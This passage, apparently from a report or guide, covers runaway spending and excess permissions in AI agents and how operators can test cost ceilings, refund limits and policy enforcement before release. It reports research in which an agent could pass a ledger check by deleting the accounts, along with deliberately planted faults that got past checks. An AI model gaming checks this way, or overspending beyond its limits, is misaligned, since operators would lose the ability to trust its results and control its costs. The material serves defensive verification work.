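GitHub issues can't give a rate of overspending because they don't supply a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or of runs in a year. Khan also chose projects and issues partly because they mentioned overspending. The issues show that overspending recurs across independently developed software, which is all he claims.

The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024, 52 from 2025 and 15 from the first four months of 2026. Far more people were using agents by 2025, and Khan changed his search method partway through, so the jump that year does not necessarily mean the problem got worse. He declines to interpret the trend.

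He is less careful when he observes that no entry records a control preventing an overrun before any user paid. This follows from how people use GitHub, since a user whose budget stopped a runaway agent at $20 has no fault to report. Successful ceilings would therefore be missing from the catalogue even if they were common.

To see whether his keywords had produced the pattern, Khan examined a second set of 20 popular agent projects, chosen by stars alone. He collected 3,461 issues and read 186 of them. He found 63 qualifying entries across 12 of the 20 projects, and the four main causes appeared again. (The main catalogue also has 63 entries, but they are different ones.) This is decent evidence that the problem extends beyond the first selection. It is weaker than the main catalogue because only one person labelled the entries, with only the title and first comment to go on for more than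 half of them. The 12-in-20 figure also counts any project with at least one report, regardless of how many users or reports the project has.

The catalogue covers popular open-source projects with English-language issues. It would not include an agent built on a closed platform, or an overrun that a company recorded only in its internal systems, such as Amazon's $1.8 million project.

### Cognizant's survey

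Surveys can include companies that never publish their losses. Cognizant (2026), a large consulting and technology firm, surveyed 250 people who manage technology costs in the United States, Britain and India. All were directors or more senior, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. The online survey ran from 27 August to 5 September 2026, and Cognizant published the results in November.

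Of the organisations surveyed, 97% had seen an agent session "escalate beyond expected cost or activity". For 36%, an escalation had a material impact on budget or operations. Loop breakers, which stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, were the least common safeguard in the survey, at 32%. Only 46% of organisations had defined when a person steps in across most of their workflows.

The 97% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts companies that have ever had a session cost more than expected. "Beyond expected" also includes small overruns, such as a session that cost $3 when somebody expected $2. If each session has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing more than expected, the chance that a company gets through n sessions without an overrun is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 3% at about 3,500 sessions. A large company could run that many in a week. The figure is therefore compatible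 with agents that behave as expected 99.9% of the time, and also with agents that overspend every day.

The 36% figure is more useful because respondents had to judge that the session did real harm, though they each decided what counted as real harm. With a random sample of 250, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, but that doesn't account for differences between people who took part and people who declined. Cognizant invited people by email and doesn't report how many declined, and managers who had recently had an expensive surprise may have been more willing to take part.

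Cognizant also has a commercial interest in its findings, since the article ends by recommending the firm's own product, AI Nexus, for making AI costs visible and predictable. That interest may have influenced which questions the firm asked and which answers it put first, because a finding that most companies had their agents under control would not have helped sell the product. It is no reason to think the firm invented its figures.

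The survey can't show whether loop breakers work, because Cognizant doesn't compare companies that have them with those that don't. Companies with breakers might even report more bad sessions, if they installed the breakers after an expensive one or if they notice more of them. Cognizant also reports that 72% of organisations had gone over budget on AI, but cautions that this doesn't prove runaway agents were the cause.

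Respondents also reported which safeguards they had, but nobody tested them. A company with a $50 cap in a gateway that has no database would have answered yes to a question about spending limits. The true share with working loop breakers is therefore probably lower than 32%, though some respondents may not have known about breakers their engineers had built.

SecurityBrief US reports another survey, in which 86% of respondents had investigated at least one AI-related security or operational incident in the previous 12 months. For 21%, the most serious security incident had cost $1 million or more. These figures are even harder to apply to the refund agent, because an "AI-related incident" could be an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot, and an investigation doesn't mean anything had gone wrong.

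### Counting permissions directly

The evidence on permissions is better than surveys, because outsiders can sometimes inspect permissions without relying on anyone's memory. MiniScope counts connectors with unnecessary scopes, and SkillScope counts over-privileged skills, each out of a known total. Both studies cover packages and connectors that people can install. Neither counted the permissions of agents at work inside companies, where an operator may give an installed connector a narrower credential or a much wider one.

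Mandiant reports that basic security measures were often missing from the AI projects of companies it assessed. The companies generally had no register of the systems and software they ran, and language models were exposing old mistakes in access rights by making internal files easy to search. A company without a register can't use one to look up what an agent is connected to, which supports starting the permission check from the credentials. Mandiant gives no counts, and its evidence comes from companies that paid for an assessment, which may be more careful than average or may have called for help because they had a problem.

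Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a review of 70 open-source agent projects, of which 42 (60%) used some version of an unstructured loop, where the model chooses each next step and determines when the task is finished. The design of such a loop supplies no stopping point of its own, so the operator has to find out whether something else does, such as a spending cap. The figure doesn't show how many of the 42 projects had a cap.

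## Published guidance, the release procedure and tests of the check itself

Several organisations publish guidance that an operator could turn into a check before release. Depending on the guidance, the operator has to produce a document, a setting or a test. For the refund agent's $20 ceiling, a document might state that the budget is $20 a day. A setting would be the figure in the gateway's configuration, and a test would show that the gateway refused a call when spending reached the limit. Only the test is direct evidence that the ceiling works, and the organisations rarely ask for one.

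### What the guidance requires

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, produced the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. One entry covers agents that misuse legitimate tools, and another covers abuse of identity and privilege, such as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope (OWASP, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* names excess privilege as one cause of tool misuse.

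The recommended remedies are mostly settings. For tool misuse, Resilient Cyber lists least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, sandboxes, controls on outgoing traffic and "least agency", which limits how much an agent may do on its own. The security vendor Aikido mentions one kind of test. Under the entry on errors that spread from one agent to others, it says operators should test multi-step plans before deployment. The same entry includes rate limits, which slow spending but don't cap it at a useful level. At one call a minute and up to $0.15 a call, the refund agent could still spend $216 a day.

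The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still collecting opinions. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, put a list of questions to the public. One was how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The paper sets no requirements and doesn't discuss running costs. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a practice guide with worked examples built in its laboratories. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which has replaced "AI" on the page.)

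NIST's *Back to the Future*, a more practical blog post by two of the paper's authors, warns against giving agents a person's password, long-lived keys, broad permissions or a user's own account on a computer, and against relying too much on human approval. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials. The shop can then check exactly what the refund agent's key allows, and can cancel the key without locking out a colleague. The post recommends that organisations evaluate their current practices, but it doesn't describe a test.

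Recommendation MI-18 from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, covers agents' authority. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* summarises it as establishing, inventorying and governing agents' identities before authorising them to operate. Okta, which sells identity software, adds that a central register should record each agent's owner, purpose and access to data. Such a register can be wrong about what a credential allows, but it would still help an operator who doesn't know which agents exist.

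AWS covers cost in the most detail. At level one of its five-level scale, an organisation discovers overruns from its monthly bill. At level two, it has budgets for the whole account and basic alerts. Level three adds the enforced cutoffs described earlier. At level four, the release process includes cost gates, which block a new version that raises costs. AWS describes cost governance as "continuously validated" only at level five.

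A cost gate checks a version's average cost but doesn't test its cost ceiling. If a new prompt raised the average cost of handling a complaint from $0.39 to $0.60, the gate could block that version, but a version with a low average cost would pass even if nothing could stop it in a loop. An organisation could also believe it had reached level three without ever seeing a limit block a call. AWS names AgentCore Policy among the tools for that level, but the operator may have left its engine in LOG_ONLY mode, which logs decisions without enforcing them.

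The guidance that comes closest to requiring tests is Solace's *Production Readiness Checklist*, which is for operators of the company's own software for connecting agents. Before release, operators must have restored a backup at least once and rehearsed replacing an important secret. They also send one trial task through the new deployment, because a missing credential setting silently becomes an empty value. The checklist has no item for a spending ceiling, but it requires the operator to record who pays the model provider's bill.

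| Guidance | On permissions | On running cost | What the operator mostly produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, as summarised | Least privilege for tools | Rate limits, which cap cost only loosely | Settings, with some tests of plans |
| Booth and colleagues | Questions to the public | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| NIST's blog post | Separate, narrow, short-lived credentials | Nothing | Settings |
| FINOS, as Okta describes it | An inventory of agents' identities | Not covered in the summary | A document |
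| AWS's cost levels | Outside its subject | Enforced limits from level three | Settings, with continuous validation at level five |
| Solace | A default role with least privilege | Who pays the bill | Settings and several rehearsals |

Most of this guidance recommends having policy controls but leaves the operator to find out whether they are in force. An operator can follow all of this guidance and still have a refund limit in log-only mode.

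### A release procedure

The tests described earlier for permissions, spending and policies fit into one procedure.

1. Fix the version of everything that affects the agent's behaviour or limits, and change none of it until the release.
2. Read the agent's effective permissions from its credentials and compare them with what the task needs.
3. Test the cost ceiling with a small temporary limit.
4. Test the policies with permitted and forbidden requests in the target environment.
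5. Record every result with its time, environment and version.
6. Block the release if any test fails or if nobody can tell whether it passed.
7. If someone wants to release anyway, record who granted the exception and when it ends.

For the refund agent, the components with fixed versions include the model, prompt, tool descriptions, host program, gateway, price table and policies. A name such as "latest" doesn't fix the version, because it can refer to different software tomorrow. Solace therefore has operators specify an exact program version or an identifier calculated from the program's contents. The shop should fix the version of its test scripts too, or it won't know whether a changed result came from the agent or from the tests.

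A record for the refund agent might contain these lines, under a heading with the date, the production account and the versions.

| Test | Expected | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations the payment key allows | Refunds only | Refunds only | Pass |
| Calls costing $0.13 under a temporary $0.50 limit | Gateway refuses the fourth | Gateway refused the fourth | Pass |
| Refund of $499 | Goes through | Went through | Pass |
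| Refund of $501 | Refund limit blocks it | Refused, but the decision log was unavailable | Unknown |

The last line should block the release. The refusal probably came from the refund limit, but the tester can't rule out another cause until the log is available. People under pressure to release are likely to count such a result as a pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this by having the program that verifies their own run records report failure to the release process whenever it can't complete a check, as well as when a check finds a fault. A test that never finishes should also be reported as a failure, so each test should have a deadline.

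Running a failed test again until it passes also weakens the procedure. If a faulty release has probability α of passing one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of m attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If a faulty release has a 5% chance (α) of passing each attempt, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. A fixed test in an unchanged environment should give the same result every time, so repeated attempts add risk mainly when a test involves a model or depends on timing. The shop can require someone to explain a failure before anyone repeats the test, and keep the failed result in the record.

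The record is more useful if nobody can secretly alter it later. Bhardwaj and colleagues store in each entry a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short string calculated from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the string. If someone edits an old entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. An edit to the last entry would go unnoticed because no later entry stores its hash, and someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash. Copying a hash of the latest entry somewhere that person can't edit solves both problems. A small shop could email it to the owner after each release.

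### Exceptions that end

Solace lets an operator leave an item on its checklist undone if the record names an owner for the gap and a date for fixing it, or explains why the item doesn't apply. The shop also needs to decide who may accept the risk until the gap is fixed. A developer with a deadline is a poor choice. The shop's finance manager has more reason to refuse, because they would have to explain the losses.

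Suppose the shop wants to release the agent before building a cap on total refunds per order, and the finance manager allows this until 30 November. If that date is only written in a document, it is just a declared setting, and the agent will keep issuing refunds in December unless somebody remembers to stop it. The shop can enforce the date by giving the agent a payment key that expires on 30 November. If nobody has built the cap or renewed the exception by then, the agent can no longer issue refunds and staff have to issue them by hand. This is inconvenient for customers, but it makes staff less likely to forget that the cap is missing.

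An exception is better suited to a known gap than to an unknown test result. The finance manager can estimate what a missing cap might cost, but not the risk when nobody knows whether the $500 limit works. Repeating one test would show whether it does.

### Microsoft's four stages

The procedure above takes place at the end of development, when faults are hardest to fix. *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes checks in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit at four earlier points in development.

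- **Commit**, when a developer records a change on their own computer. The toolkit checks that policy files have the right structure and searches for exposed passwords and keys.
- **Pull request**, when the developer proposes adding the change to the shared code. The toolkit checks for vulnerable components and requires a completed review form.
- **Build**, when an automated system assembles and tests the software. The toolkit validates the policies again, tests how it evaluates them and scans for security faults.
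- **Release**, just before publication. The toolkit signs the software and attaches a list of its components and a record of where they came from.

These stages should catch faults such as a typo in a policy file that silently disables every rule forbidding an action. A structural check can find a misspelled field name, but not a refund limit of 5000 that should have been 500. To help catch wrong values, the toolkit has a command that applies a policy file to a sample request and reports whether the policy allows it. The shop could store sample refunds of $499, $500 and $501 and check at every build that each gets the expected decision.

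Some checks run at more than one stage because developers can avoid the early ones. A developer might not have installed the commit checks, or might edit a file directly on GitHub's website. The later checks may still catch any mistakes.

The toolkit's commit checks start as warnings and become blocks over four weeks. In the first week, developers see each violation but can still commit. In the second, an invalid policy file blocks the commit, while the other checks still only warn. All of them block in the third week, and in the fourth the team removes the setting that lets checks warn instead of block. This schedule gives the trial a definite end and starts blocking with policy files, where a mistake is serious and the right structure is clear. However, a bad file can get past the commit stage in the first week, so the team needs a later stage that already blocks.

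All four stages examine files and software before deployment. None sends a forbidden request to the released agent in the target environment, so none would detect that production is in log-only mode. A separate part of the toolkit evaluates tool calls while the agent runs, but the shop would still have to test that part in production. The post doesn't include a check of the agent's cost ceiling. Microsoft uses these checks on the toolkit's own code, but mosiddi doesn't say how many faults they catch.

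### When a pass goes out of date

A passed test covers one version of the agent in one environment on one day. Some later changes affect only part of the check, so the shop can sometimes repeat just that part.

| Change | Example for the refund agent | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The shop adds a tool that issues vouchers | Permissions and policies, because the refund limit doesn't cover vouchers |
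| Credential | The payment company lets existing keys do more | Permissions |
| Model | The shop moves to a newer model | The cost ceiling, and rehearsals in which a tool fails |
| Price | The provider raises its prices by a quarter | The price table and the cost ceiling |
| Policy | A colleague raises the refund limit for a holiday sale | Policies, once for the higher limit and again after the sale |
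| Environment | The shop moves to a different gateway or cloud account | Everything |

The shop will know about most of these changes because its own staff make them. Running the tests on a schedule as well would help catch changes by other companies, such as Google's to its map keys. Automatic daily tests would be reasonable for the refund limit, since the requests are cheap and a working limit blocks the forbidden ones.

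But a repeated test can stop working. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish stale checks from hollow ones. A stale check starts to reject good work, so people complain and someone fixes it. A hollow check still runs and passes but no longer tests anything, and nobody complains. The researchers expect hollow checks to be more common but haven't measured this.

If every run used the same $2,000 test order, the refund test would stop checking the refund policy on its fourth run. Each run successfully refunds $499, leaving a balance of $1,501 on the first run, $1,002 on the second, $503 on the third and $4 on the fourth. The payment service would then refuse the fourth run's $501 request for exceeding the balance, even if the refund policy had disappeared. The tester would still see one success and one refusal, as on the earlier runs. Using a new test order for each run avoids the problem, and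 the tester could also detect it in the decision log.

### A check that passes when there is nothing to check

A release check can also be faulty from the start. Bhardwaj and colleagues found two kinds of fault in their own software, which sets tasks for agents and uses separate programs to check the results. They call the first kind vacuity, meaning that a check's condition holds when the thing it should examine is missing or empty.

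One of their tasks gave an agent a set of financial transactions that didn't balance. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The instructions prohibited deleting anything, but the check didn't enforce that.

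The fault is hard to see in a review because each line of such a check looks correct. Suppose the shop's release script lists the policies on the production gateway and fails if any is in LOG_ONLY. If the script queries the wrong account, it gets an empty list and passes. A cost check that looks for any day with spending above $20 would also pass if the gateway had stopped recording costs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same fault in their own software's tests, where 14 of 2,811 were vacuous. One security test checked that no tool accepted a file path. It still passed after they disabled tool registration, because there were then no tools to examine. Their first scanner for vacuous tests recognised only one of the two ways such a test can be written.

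A check should first confirm that its target exists. The shop's script should fail if the named gateway has no policy called RefundLimit. It should also confirm that the expected number of tests ran. One pattern in Microsoft's toolkit shows why. A final job approves a change if no other job has failed, even if the system skipped some because no relevant file had changed. This saves time during development. But if the shop's policy test runs only when a YAML file changes, and the refund limit is in a JSON file, an edit to the limit would skip the test and still be approved. (YAML and JSON are two common formats for settings.) For a release, the shop should count a skipped test as unknown.

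### A check that relies on the subject's own answer

The second kind of fault is self-attestation, in which the thing being checked supplies the value that decides the result. The value exists, and the condition it must meet may be strict, so requiring a value to be present doesn't help.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found an example in a program that installed their software. The program failed on the many computers that block that kind of installation. The program's test had missed this because it used a stand-in for the computer that allowed every installation. When they rewrote the test to check where the program installed the software, the old version of the program failed five of seven cases.

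The shop would make this mistake if it tested the host program against a simulated payment service that refuses refunds above $500. The test would show only how the simulation behaves, and the real service might have no limit. Asking the refund agent what it may do is a simpler form of the same mistake, because its answer comes from the prompt and the tool descriptions, not from its credentials.

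Microsoft's review form relies on self-attestation by design. The toolkit requires the person proposing a change to complete a checklist covering areas such as security and privacy. It checks that the sections are present but can't verify that anyone did the reviews. The form therefore isn't evidence about an agent's permissions, though it may still be useful because it reminds people to do the reviews and records who claimed to have done them.

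Solace warns about a similar problem with one of its status pages. The page reports that the system is running whenever it can respond, even if important components have failed. Operators should use a separate health service that reports on the components.

The remedy is to get the answer from a source the agent can't control. For a permission, that source is the service that accepts the credential. For spending, it is the provider's usage record rather than the agent's own estimate.

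### Planting faults to see whether the check finds them

One way to test a check is to introduce faults on purpose and count how many it misses. Bhardwaj and colleagues catalogued 69 tasks from areas such as law, finance and software, and used this method on the 57 that suited it. For each of these, they took work that the check had accepted and damaged it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in checks that had already passed review and reached users. In 20 cases a check accepted faulty work, and in 14 more it still did so after a partial repair. Another 11 checks reported that they couldn't run when they should have rejected the work, and two rejected good work. The paper describes all 47 defects as vacuity, but the two that rejected good work don't fit its definition.

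Their measurements were faulty at first too. The program that ran the tests could handle only one type of check, so it covered only 34 of the 57 tasks and didn't report the rest as missing. After they fixed this, 84 of 233 damaged or harmlessly altered samples produced no verdict and dropped out of the results. The error rate looked perfect because it left out the difficult cases. A release report of "no failures" can mislead in the same way unless it includes the number of tests that reached a result.

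After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 samples with planted defects. A program had made 171 of these, mostly by emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler. Five coding agents had written the other 38 after seeing each task's purpose but not its check. When a check misses none of n planted faults, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Bhardwaj and colleagues use is

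z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

For 209 faults, that is 1.8%. They then left the checks unchanged and planted a new kind of fault that kept a file's structure but removed its content. A contract, for example, kept its headings but lost the clauses under them. This time the checks accepted 14 of 60 faulty samples, or 23.3%.

These two results are compatible, because the 1.8% allows only for chance among faults of the original kinds. The repairs had removed the weaknesses those faults exposed, so repeating the test with the same kinds of fault could reveal little about other weaknesses. Three of the 14 misses came from checks with a weakness that Bhardwaj and colleagues had already repaired in another check, without looking for it in similar ones. An organization that finds one policy in log-only mode should check all its other policies for the same problem before repeating the test.

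The shop can run a small version of this experiment on a copy of its production environment that can't reach real customers or money. It might plant these faults one at a time and run the release check after each.

- Put the policy engine into LOG_ONLY.
- Raise the limit in RefundLimit to 5,000 without changing the name.
- Start the model gateway without its database.
- Set the model's price to zero.
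- Leave a spare payment key in the host program.

The release check should block all five faults. If it misses the spare key, for example, the permission check probably started from the tool list instead of the credentials. Even if the shop catches all five, the formula gives an upper limit of 43% on the share of such faults it might miss, and the next trial should use different faults.

Anyone who plants a fault has to make sure it is one. Bhardwaj and colleagues initially counted 21 misses in the second experiment, but seven of those samples still met the task's requirement. One task required that tests contain no fixed delays, and emptying the tests had removed the delays. The checks had correctly accepted these seven samples, so the final count was 14.

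An organization might also have a language model review its policies and settings. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that this can't increase the number of faulty releases that pass, as long as each release must pass both the model's review and the ordinary tests. The review can then only block more releases, some of which may be good. If the model's approval could replace a test, an attacker who misled the model could get a faulty release through.

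### Removing the enforcement

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking of every declared limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If no test fails, nobody would notice that the limit had stopped working. They began asking this after finding the six unenforced bounds mentioned earlier. "Unenforced" is slightly too strong for the main example, a time limit, because their software did check it, though only between attempts.

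They now apply the question to that limit by removing the code that enforces it, and a test with a two-second limit then runs for about 60 seconds and fails. The shop can do the same with the refund limit by detaching the policy in its copy of the production environment. The $501 refund should then go through, and the release check should report a failure. If the check still passes, something other than the policy is refusing the refund, or the test isn't reaching the payment service.

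Enforcing a limit can also reveal that its value is wrong. In 65 of the 69 tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues had allowed 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts. This caused no trouble in tests with a scripted worker that needed about 0.4 seconds per attempt. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, so most runs would have ended during the first or second attempt once the limit worked. The researchers recalculated the limits at 90 seconds per attempt plus the time reserved for a handoff. Before release, the shop should run its agent on a realistic day's complaints with the $20 ceiling in force. If the ceiling stops the agent by noon, it may be working correctly but set too low.

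Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only their own system. They wrote the tasks and checks, chose most of the faults and decided which findings to accept. The 47 defects and the 23.3% miss rate therefore can't serve as estimates for another company's release checks. The examples are better evidence that the two kinds of fault exist and can survive review.

Two commercial coding agents that had not written the checking software examined it and found three cases of self-attestation. The planted faults could not have exposed these errors, because the faults altered the work being checked, not the software checking it. This suggests that whoever writes the shop's release check shouldn't be the only person to choose the faults. A colleague could plant one without revealing which, and see whether the check blocks the release.
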